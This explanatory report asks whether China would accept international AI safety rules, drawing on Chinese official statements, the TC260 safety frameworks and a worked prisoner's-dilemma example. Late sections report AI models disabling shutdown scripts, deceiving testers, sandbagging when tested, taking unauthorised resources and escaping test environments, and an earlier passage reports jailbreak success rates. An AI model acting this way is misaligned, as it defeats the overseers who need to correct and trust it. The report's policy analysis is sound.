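# Would China Join International AI Safety Rules?

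## What would it mean for China to join international AI safety rules?

International AI safety rules are commitments between governments to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Whether China would accept such rules and keep to them matters because many of these systems come from China and the United States, and rules that left out either country would leave much of the risk in place. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, counts 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025.

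The United States leads China in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four months to fourteen. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) later gave the best American model a lead of only 2.7% in March 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late 2026, raised the possibility of a nine-month lag as Chinese developers lost access to advanced chips. These figures need not conflict, because the first compares scores and the second compares time. On any of these estimates, Chinese companies can probably build within about a year what American companies can build today.

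Many of the leading Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the models, and nobody can undo the release. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models worldwide have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A safety rule that bound only American companies would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, perhaps usefully, but not stop it.

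China also affects whether anyone makes rules at all. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Qi (2026) relayed the remark from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, favours slowing down but accepts a similar limit, that democracies can slow by no more than their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and got no clear answer. She suspects that the worry is more psychological than technical, and that "get ahead first" could always be used to argue against regulation, however large the lead.

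People often confuse the claim that the United States would lose by restraining itself alone with the claim that China would refuse to restrain itself too, or would sign and then cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* parodies this confusion, with a supporter who keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable pause and an opponent who keeps rebutting a unilateral one. Someone can accept the first claim and still favour a mutual agreement. Only the second claim is an argument against an agreement that binds both sides, and there is evidence about Chinese behaviour to help assess it.

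### Externalities and the harms at issue

An externality is a harm or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it. If a household burns its rubbish in the garden, the smoke drifts into the house next door, and the household has little reason to take the neighbours' coughing into account. A law can deal with this within one country, but countries have no common authority to pass one for all of them, so governments turn to agreements.

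In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use "safety" to refer to the dangers of advanced AI, and argue that competition pushes even well-meaning developers to neglect them. Optimists about China joining also start from these dangers. They argue that if harm from AI reaches China wherever the system was built, Chinese leaders have reason to want rules that bind everyone.

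That argument rests mainly on three harms. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. A system that had copied itself onto rented servers abroad would already be a problem for another country. The second is help with biological or chemical weapons, where a model supplies knowledge that a small group would otherwise lack. A pathogen released in one country can infect people in any other. The third is autonomous cyberattack, in which an AI system finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks with little human direction. In each case, the victims may live far from the developer and may have had no part in the decision to build or release the system.

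The case for international AI rules is strongest where a harm crosses borders and governments agree that it is a harm. Many AI harms don't meet both conditions, or meet them only weakly. A chatbot answer that Beijing treats as incitement to subvert the state is lawful speech in many other places. Each government can police such answers under its own law and would not want to adopt a foreign government's definition. Bias in hiring software and leaks of personal data are serious, but one country's failure to deal with them does not usually endanger another's population.

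### Two meanings of *anquan*

That distinction is hard to see in Chinese official texts because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and in official use it also covers political stability and control of information. English speakers in AI policy often use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against deliberate attack.

The English words "safety" and "security" both give a poor idea of what China's national standard for generative AI services covers. Its Chinese drafters used "security requirements" in the English title, while translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because they judged that the text mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) lists 31 risks in its appendix. Eight concern violations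 of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, the rights of individuals, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine. None mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. To pass, a service must produce content free of all 31 risks in at least 90% of sampled outputs, so a model could pass and still explain how to culture a pathogen.

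The drafters wrote this standard for services that can shape public opinion, so its omission of the graver risks does not prove that Chinese officials ignore them. In September 2025, a group of Chinese technical bodies published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found nearly thirty risks in it, including terrorists' access to weapons knowledge, criminal use of open-weight models and loss of human control. The 2026 update also includes warnings about cyberattacks that AI makes more sophisticated and easier to scale, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. But the framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer judge that the main driver of China's binding AI rules up to late 2025 was control of politically sensitive content.

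Observers have interpreted this ambiguity differently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that China cares about the same safety risks as his side does. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about that belief. Its example of "imagined convergence" is a pledge on *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. In practice, it is better to judge a Chinese text by the harms it names than by the word in its title.

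### Four levels of commitment

"Joining" can mean anything from signing a paragraph to admitting inspectors. Four levels of commitment are worth separating, in rough order of what they cost a government:

1. a declaration of shared aims;
2. notification of incidents and exchange of safety information;
3. common standards for testing models;
4. binding, verified limits on what may be built.

A level 1 declaration requires diplomats to agree on wording and a leader or minister to endorse it. No law has to change, and nobody checks compliance. The main risk for a government is embarrassment if its later conduct contradicts the text. A word like *anquan* reduces that risk, because two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. A declaration that names loss of control or biological weapons is more useful than one about safety in general, because later negotiators can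 build on it.

At Level 2, a government promises to warn others of serious incidents, so its own companies must first report failures they would rather hide. The government then has to tell a rival something awkward, possibly before it knows what went wrong, and the warning may reveal what its systems can do. The planned incident channel between China and the United States is a Level 2 commitment. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said in December 2026 that the two sides would need to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents must be reported, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Without an agreed list of those incidents, either side could report nothing and still keep its promise.

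At level 3, governments agree on how to test models, so that officials in Washington can learn something from a test run in Shanghai. An obvious candidate is a test of how much a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. This requires trained evaluators, shared methods and some agreement on which scores should cause alarm. It also requires some openness about dangerous capabilities, which neither military would welcome. Sheehan and Singer describe the measurement of AI risks as immature everywhere, and China's evaluation system for frontier risks as behind the American one. Baker and colleagues point out that even if measurement were perfect, knowing that a model scored below a threshold would not show whether the threshold was the right one.

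Level 4 is a binding agreement with verification, which creates legal obligations between states and lets each party check that the others are keeping them. The agreement might forbid the wide release of any model that fails an agreed test, or cap the computing power used in training. A government would have to impose these limits on its own companies and on any state or military laboratory, give up advantages it might have gained, and let others check its compliance. Baker and colleagues argue that most states would want verification before they accepted the limits, because one-sided restraint could leave a country strategically weaker.

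They would have to check whether operators are using large numbers of AI chips as declared, and whether undeclared data centres exist. The proposed tools range from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the full text of an example treaty, shows how far level 4 can go. The treaty's parties would hold off developing AI much more powerful than today's until it could be done safely, and would bring existing AI chips under monitoring.

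The order of these levels is only rough. A secretive government might find it easier to adopt a common test, run it at home and publish a summary than to call a rival about an accident at a military laboratory. One level also doesn't automatically lead to the next.

China could accept commitments at some levels and reject them at others, as recent Chinese statements suggest. At the Hong Kong forum where Gong spoke, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, rejected American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount". Gong also wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, but he urged mandatory incident reporting. He therefore supported a level 2 commitment while opposing a general slowdown, which would be level 4. Gao would still allow restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Beijing might accept a narrow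 limit of that kind but not a general slowdown, although both men are advisers and neither can commit the government.

American analysts have made similar distinctions. Before the US-China talks of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, expected no treaty but thought it was worth trying to discuss loss of control. Sceptics who say that China would never agree usually mean level 4. A Chinese signature on a level 1 declaration does not refute them, but even if they are right about level 4, that would not rule out Chinese agreement at levels 2 and 3.

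### Who decides in Beijing

How much a Chinese statement matters depends heavily on who made it. In China the Communist Party directs the government, so the most senior decisions come from Party bodies.

- The Politburo is the Party's leadership group of about two dozen senior officials. Its Standing Committee, a smaller group under Xi Jinping, is the highest decision-making body in the country.
- The State Council is China's cabinet. The premier heads it, and it supervises the ministries and issues regulations.
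- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI.
- TC260 is a standards committee that works under the CAC. It writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and it published the AI Safety Governance Framework together with the national computer emergency response centre.
- The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad and handles much of its diplomacy on AI, including the promotion of WAICO, an intergovernmental AI organisation that China founded with other states in July 2026.

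The advisers, universities and expert networks around these bodies can shape what officials think, but they do not sign agreements. One of them is CnAISDA, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Foreigners meet people from these groups far more often than they meet the Politburo.

Different levels of commitment would probably involve different parts of this system. Foreign ministry officials could negotiate most of a declaration. A regulator such as the CAC would need to collect incident reports from companies, and common tests would need the kind of technical work that TC260 already does. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with comparable guidance. A verified limit on what Chinese companies and the armed forces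 may build would affect both economic growth and military power, and it is hard to imagine anyone below the Standing Committee agreeing to that.

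## What is the externality argument, and does it follow?

China's leaders would need a strong reason to accept a costly limit on frontier AI, and optimists find one in cross-border harm. Their argument can be reconstructed in five steps, which come from no single official or scholar:

1. Some harms from advanced AI cross borders.
2. These harms can reach China whoever built the system.
3. Chinese policymakers believe this.
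4. So they want foreign developers restrained.
5. So they would accept limits on Chinese developers in return.

Several people have come close to saying this. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", according to the press article *MAD problem*. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) goes from the third step almost to the last, stating that China's government and AI community know the risks well and that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". Few people would dispute that coordination is possible, but the five steps are meant to show that China *would* agree, which is a much stronger claim.

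The first two steps are the most secure. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, point out that it makes no difference whether an attacker with AI lives in Dalian, Dallas or Delhi. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes a worse case in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), in which a group could spread one attack across American and Chinese models to disguise where it came from. Neither government could then protect itself by policing only its own developers.

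AI models from China can also cause harm abroad. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which standard tricks for bypassing safety controls drew harmful answers from a 2025 DeepSeek model 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. The model is old and the testers work for China's rival, but the gap is large. Any agreement on cross-border harm would have to cover harm from China as well as harm to it.

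Public statements offer at least some support for the third step. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi have both called for measures to prevent loss of human control over AI, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. There is also reason to think a one-party state would mean it. Sihao Huang, then a technology policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2024 that safety disasters such as Chernobyl and the outbreak of COVID in China have long threatened the legitimacy of authoritarian governments.

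The fourth step is easy to accept but proves little, and the argument depends almost entirely on the fifth. A country that trails in AI would like the leader to slow down even if it didn't fear AI. Chinese support for limits on American developers therefore can't show that China is motivated by concern about cross-border harm.

### Safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it, even those who did not pay, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A lighthouse is the usual example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether this idea helps with advanced AI, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The paper's contributors include scholars at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so the framing is not purely Western.

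If AI safety is a public good, countries have an incentive to leave it to others, as they do in climate policy. A country that closes a coal plant pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so each country would prefer that others close theirs. A country that delays a risky AI system is in a similar position. Countries may therefore end up with too little safety even when they all agree it is worth having.

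Some kinds of safety also depend on the least careful participant. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that the United States and China cannot make AI safe on their own, because some of the most useful protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to exist worldwide. An attacker with an AI-designed pathogen needs only one lax laboratory. A deal between Washington and Beijing would give them less protection than their efforts warranted, unless they also helped or pressed other countries to follow.

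Chinese speakers also use the phrase "public goods", often with a different emphasis. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in 2026, reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* that people there seemed to talk most about providing global public goods. His main example is the free release of Chinese models. An open-weight model fits the economist's definition because anyone can download it and one person's copy leaves no less for others. But if the model can help someone make a weapon, anyone can get that help too. Someone who praises AI as a public good may therefore be praising a release that a safety rule would forbid.

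### A worked example

A small example helps to show what cross-border harm does to a government's incentives. The numbers are invented and purely illustrative.

Two states each choose to go "safe" or "fast" with AI. A state that goes fast gains 10 and its rival loses 10, so if both go fast, the gains and losses cancel. Each state that goes fast also adds a 5% chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100, which is an expected loss of 5 for each. If only one state goes fast, its expected payoff is 10 − 5 = +5, and its rival's is −10 − 5 = −15. If both go fast, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%, and each state's expected loss is about 10.

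| State A's payoff, then State B's | B goes safe | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes safe | 0, 0 | −15, +5 |
| A goes fast | +5, −15 | −10, −10 |

If A expects B to go safe, going fast gives A +5 instead of 0. If A expects B to go fast, going fast gives A −10 instead of −15. A does better by 5 from racing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both race and lose 10 each, though both could have had 0 by going safe.

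Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the situation in the right-hand column when he said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as the Center for American Progress reported. If China is certain to race, he is right on these numbers, but that is only an argument against the US pausing alone.

Now suppose a catastrophe strikes only the state that caused it. A lone racer still gets +5, while its rival loses only the 10 from falling behind. If both race, each loses 5. The temptation to race is unchanged, because a state is still 5 better off racing, whatever the other does.

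The reason is that each state controls only the risk it creates. It already counts the damage its own catastrophe would do at home, but it has no selfish reason to count the damage next door, and it faces the danger from its rival's systems whether or not it races. Let *g* be the gain from going fast, *p* the added chance of catastrophe and *C* the damage to each state. Going fast is worthwhile for a state whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *C*, whether or not the harm crosses a border. An agreement, however, spares each state an expected loss of *p* × *C* (5 on the numbers above) if the harm stays at home and twice that (10) if it crosses.

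Cross-border harm makes a deal more valuable to China, but it doesn't make China more willing to hold back alone. The externality argument therefore gives Chinese leaders a good reason to negotiate but no reason to keep a promise that nobody can check.

A severe enough catastrophe would remove the incentive to race. If each state would lose 300, a lone racer gets 10 − 15 = −5. Holding back is then better even if the rival races, so each state has reason to do so without a treaty. The incentive to race disappears at a loss of 200, where the expected loss from a state's own racing equals the gain. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, says in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose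 control".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the same case at length in *Against racing to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that at least equals the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They use a prisoner's dilemma much like the one above to describe how supporters of racing see the world, then argue that these supporters have the payoffs wrong because racing brings several separate dangers, including a preventive war by a country that fears losing, and the winner might not gain the dominance it hoped for. If they are right, reality is closer to the 300 version. But for predicting what China will do, it matters more whether Chinese leaders believe that.

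A disaster could change their minds quickly. Chan can imagine both countries pausing development on their own after a major AI-related cyberattack or biological incident. Even without a disaster, a government worried about its own systems may tighten its rules without waiting for a treaty. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel" as modest and pragmatic.

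### Where the fifth step can fail

In the table, each state does best when it goes fast and its rival goes safe. A government could therefore understand the externality and call for global rules, yet still hope that they would bind mainly other states. It would be trying to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing its share. Its concern about the harm doesn't show that it would accept limits on itself. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found Beijing's safety concerns rising but still tied to geopolitical competition and technological advancement.

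To get from the fourth step to the fifth, Chinese leaders would have to believe that the United States will hold back only if China does, that it would keep its word, and that it would notice if China cheated. Playing the game every year can help, because a state that cheats gains 5 once and then loses 10 in every later year, once its rival starts racing too. But the threat of retaliation works only if the rival can see the cheating. It also fails if a single year of cheating could decide the contest permanently. Many people who expect AGI soon believe it could, so they would think the gain from cheating is too large for the deal to be safe.

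Huang suggests ways to change the payoffs. Governments can link AI to other issues, so that a country that cheats on one loses on another, and they can build tools for checking compliance. The leader can also make a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. In the example, if sharing cut the gain from going fast from 10 to 4, the gain would no longer outweigh the racer's own risk of 5. Huang also favours a more one-sided method: using export controls to stay so far ahead that there is no race. This may well reassure Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to suspect that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind.

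Free-riding gets worse as more countries become able to build dangerous systems. If the United States and China both hold back, a third country may gain more from going fast than it would have before, while those two bear the burden of restraint. Neither government would want to give up an advantage that another country could then take.

A disagreement about the size of the risk can do even more damage. In the version where a catastrophe means a loss of 300, suppose that A puts the added risk from each racer at 5% and B puts it at 1%. A will hold back whatever B does, because racing would gain it 10 but add 15 in expected harm. B expects its own racing to add only 3 in harm, so it expects to gain 7 by racing alone and 0 by signing an agreement. B has no reason to sign unless A offers it something else, which leaves A in the weaker bargaining position because it sees the greater risk.

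It is hard to say which state in the example China would be. Chinese experts tend to see AI as closer to nuclear power than to a nuclear weapon, according to *MAD problem*, and Chan doubts that Beijing is focused on AGI at all. That could make China the relaxed state, with little reason to sign. But a government that does not expect AGI also sees less to gain from racing towards it, so it might go slowly out of indifference. That indifference could disappear after one impressive American result.

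Agreement should be easier to reach on narrower dangers. R. David Edelman of MIT, who has taken part in unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries clearly worry about malicious groups getting hold of AI for biological or cyber attacks. Neither government gains much when a public chatbot explains how to culture a pathogen. If the gain from allowing this were 2 instead of 10 in the example, each government would do better to forbid it at the original level of risk, even without a treaty. Under a general slowdown, each government would have to give up far more. The externality argument therefore supports a rule against helping terrorists much better than it supports a cap on what China may build.

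### The rival reading

Sceptics explain China's safety language more simply, as a bid for status, influence over other countries, and relief from American export controls. On this reading, even if Chinese leaders fear AI, that fear does little to explain what they say abroad.

The timing of China's Global AI Governance Initiative fits, since China announced it in October 2023, on the eve of Britain's AI Safety Summit and soon after Xi had proposed an AI study group for the BRICS countries. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* describes the study group as a "Global South" alternative to Western efforts. In the initiative, China claimed that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. Chinese diplomats have also complained at the UN of a developed country that builds "small clubs" around new technology. Huang takes this to mean the United States and its chip controls.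 According to Knight and Singer, when American officials brought technical experts to the first official AI talks in 2024, China sent diplomats who were more concerned with those controls.

China's official language on AI has also changed in step with international discussion. Huang writes that until about 2021, Chinese statements stressed ethics, privacy and human rights. In 2021 China joined a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance with AI, while Chinese companies were selling advanced surveillance systems to the country's police. Around 2022 and 2023 the emphasis moved to safety, as it did elsewhere. Since the government signed the UNESCO declaration despite its own practice, it could just as easily sign one about loss of control.

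A trailing power looks responsible when it calls for restraint. If the call succeeds, the leader slows down, and if nothing happens, Washington gets the blame. The China Media Project describes Beijing, Brussels and Washington as "competing for the high ground" in the emerging system of AI governance, and a country can do that without believing the warnings about catastrophe.

If Chinese leaders wanted chips above all, though, they might have welcomed the Trump administration's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a better chip than China could previously buy. Chan says Beijing in effect declined because it did not want to depend on American suppliers. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, so China may still want looser export controls on better ones, but access to American hardware cannot be the whole motive.

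Motives can also be mixed. Labenz calls China's talk of global public goods both a "sincere aspiration" and a "strategic positioning move", and a mix seems more likely than either motive alone. Even a government that joins an agreement mainly for prestige has a reason to comply if others can detect violations. The rival reading is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust speeches than to expect China to refuse every deal.

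### Four tests

Both readings predict the same speeches, so more speeches will not show which is right. The readings differ over what China would do when safety is expensive or inconvenient, which suggests four tests.

1. **Does China accept costs at home?** A government that fears dangerous AI should be willing to delay its own companies' products or make them pay for testing. Cheap rules tell us little. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, China punished him and outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind, as Knight and Singer recount, but probably few Chinese companies had money at stake. AI companies have a great deal. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with any release over the previous year, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review that cites Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety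 organisation. That count covers what companies disclose, and some may test without publishing.

2. **Does China care about harm that its own models do abroad?** This is the best test for free-riding. A government that cared only about harm reaching China would have little reason to worry about a Chinese model used against a hospital in Delhi. A government that wanted a reciprocal deal would treat such harm as part of the price. Restraint would also cost something, because a country that is behind benefits when open-weight releases wear down the leader's advantage, as Bourgon points out.

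3. **Does China accept outside checks?** The rival reading predicts warm words about principles and resistance to inspectors. But refusal is weak evidence, since Chan thinks that neither country would accept intrusive monitoring by the other, and a sincere government might refuse out of distrust. Acceptance would be much stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why a government that only wanted prestige would let foreigners into its data centres.

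4. **Does China keep contacts open when relations sour?** A quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs does not make a pathogen less dangerous. If Beijing values safety talks for their own sake, it should protect them from such quarrels, while a government that saw them as a favour to Washington would be tempted to suspend them. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has lasted seven years, on what Edelman calls mutual interest and not mutual trust. That is mildly encouraging. But governments can disown unofficial talks whenever they like, so official channels are the harder test.

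China could pass some of these tests and fail others. If it imposed burdensome rules at home but refused outside checks, it would resemble a state in the 300 version of the example, which is frightened enough to restrain itself but doesn't trust its rival enough to sign. If it welcomed talks but did nothing about its own exports, free-riding would be the better explanation.

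## What do China's leaders and their advisers say about AI risk?

Speeches are weak evidence that China would accept limits on itself. They are more relevant to the third step of the externality argument, that Chinese policymakers believe AI harm can reach China no matter who built the system. But a statement supports that step only if it is fairly specific, because an official who warns about AI risk may be thinking of a foreign model attacking Chinese networks, a domestic chatbot undermining the Party, or an economy cut off from advanced chips. An agreement on frontier AI would address the first but probably not the other two.

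### The official record since 2023

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Danger described |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the United Nations | UN Security Council | AI that escapes human control |
| July 2024 | The Party's Central Committee, in its Third Plenum decision | Officials across China | Threats to public safety at home |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier and member of the Standing Committee | World Economic Forum in Davos | Reckless competition between countries |
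| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, Party leader and president | Foreign leaders and delegates in Shanghai | Loss of control, misuse and unequal access to AI |

Zhang wanted regulation to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects Chinese statements. His warning at least fits the externality argument, since a runaway system could come from any country. But in the passage MIRI quotes, he named no country as the source of the danger and proposed no restrictions on Chinese developers.

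The Third Plenum decision probably carried more weight inside China, because the Party uses such meetings to set its economic and social plans for years ahead. In it, the Party called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that the Party left the risks undefined. The decision placed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". Concern about frontier AI was easier to find in the commentary that followed. Writing in the Party newspaper, People's Daily, a senior official in Jiangsu province called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

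Ding came closest to describing a race that both sides lose. He told the Davos audience that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected danger. He said China "will not engage in reckless international competition", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Ding also heads the Party commission on science and technology, so AI is among his responsibilities. In the same speech he argued that safety makes faster development possible, comparing it to the brakes on a car, which a driver must be able to trust before accelerating on a motorway.

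In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of analysts' comments, that his fullest remarks on AI had come from such sessions, but that outsiders saw only summaries. Remarks at a closed meeting should be better evidence of leaders' views than speeches at Davos, because there are no foreigners to impress, but the Party decides what goes into the summaries, which foreigners also read. At another session in January 2026, Xi raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general.

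### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI gathering, with a speech on 17 July 2026. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists heads of state and government among the guests. Arcesati believes the speech contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI.

Xi's speech makes four main points, on openness and innovation, risk, cultural diversity, and global governance, in that order. On risk, the official English version, *Full text* (2026), has him calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence, he asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported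 this as a criticism of American curbs on sharing technology. On global governance, he wants to prevent "new historical injustice" by helping poorer countries gain access to AI. He calls for measures to "forestall loss of control" only near the end of the speech.

His specific promises were all about access. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and let 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. He gave no number or deadline for anything on safety. He also did not describe a foreign AI system harming China, although he had an obvious opportunity.

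"Loss of control" (失控) still matters. Chinese officials have long said that AI should be "controllable" (可控), a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thinks "loss of control" is more likely to mean AI systems that misbehave. She also points to Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, which might show concern about flaws in the models themselves as well as about how people use them. But she thinks Chinese leaders may not share the worry of many Western safety researchers that a very capable system could pursue goals its makers never intended. The day before the speech, the Party's main theoretical journal published an essay that used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power.

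Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed both the wording on safety and its prominence. In the past, leaders tended to put safety at the bottom of their remarks on AI. She attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models, since officials could treat the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while China's lagged. A country near the frontier faces more risk from its own systems, but it also benefits more from sounding responsible to foreign customers. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

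### Three versions of the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework shows more clearly than the speeches which dangers Chinese officials and experts have in mind. TC260 published the first version in September 2024. Its stated purpose was to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project in China.

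That version already included the two most serious dangers, misuse and loss of control. The misuse it covered included AI that could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. On loss of control, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that version to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

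Version 2.0, from September 2025, added detail on three subjects.

- **Open-weight models.** Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. A flaw in a published model can spread to every system that others build on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The remedy was thin, since TC260 asked only for better assessment of how flaws spread.
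- **Weapons knowledge.** The drafters warned that terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge through AI systems that look up outside documents while answering. They recommended keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of training data.
- **Loss of control.** The new version imagined a sudden leap in intelligence before a system began to seek resources and power. It recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and said that humans should keep the final decision. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the change to threats to human survival.

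TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, reports as actual behaviour much of what was speculation in earlier versions. Its preface describes AI as showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own progress by helping to improve AI systems. It also raises the question of whether the pace and direction of this process could exceed human foresight and control.

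The same document lists ways a model may depart from its operators' expectations. To complete a task, it may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do, or refuse instructions. The document also cites examples from industry reports. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

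TC260 named no companies, but the last example resembles an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had urged particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack real systems. A Chinese model has also got past a test environment, according to researchers cited by The Standard. They said Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

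Despite these dangers, the drafters' statement of principles calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), while treating risk prevention as the starting point and goal of governance. The principles come closest to an international safety rule in calling for research towards agreed norms on catastrophic AI risk, but they do not propose adopting any.

Version 3.0 also shows how quickly Chinese officials adopt Xi's language. In Shanghai, he had asked four questions that he said were posed by the times, beginning with how people should get along with "thinking machines". Two months later, TC260 presented its framework as part of the search for the correct answers. It repeated his formula about risk awareness and his list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response. Some of this may be ritual, since Chinese officials routinely borrow a leader's phrases. But the drafters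 did more than copy Xi, because they added concrete examples of deception and escape that he had not mentioned.

### Is the framework written for foreigners?

Sheehan and Singer considered whether TC260 wrote version 2.0 to impress foreigners or for Chinese regulators and companies, and concluded that the audience was mainly domestic. If they are right, the text is more likely to reflect what Chinese officials think and what they plan to require. A text written to impress foreigners would be weak evidence of Chinese policy.

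Some evidence suggests the framework was aimed at a foreign audience. The drafters linked it to China's international initiative, issued an official English translation and called for countries to share information about AI threats. But it was released during China's Cybersecurity Week, an event for the Chinese public, rather than a week later at the UN General Assembly, where China promoted a separate and vaguer plan for spreading AI through the economy.

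The work that followed each release is stronger evidence that the government wanted the framework for more than diplomacy. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 issued a draft map of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, later took effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer also noted that the framework did not prepare for any particular international agreement.

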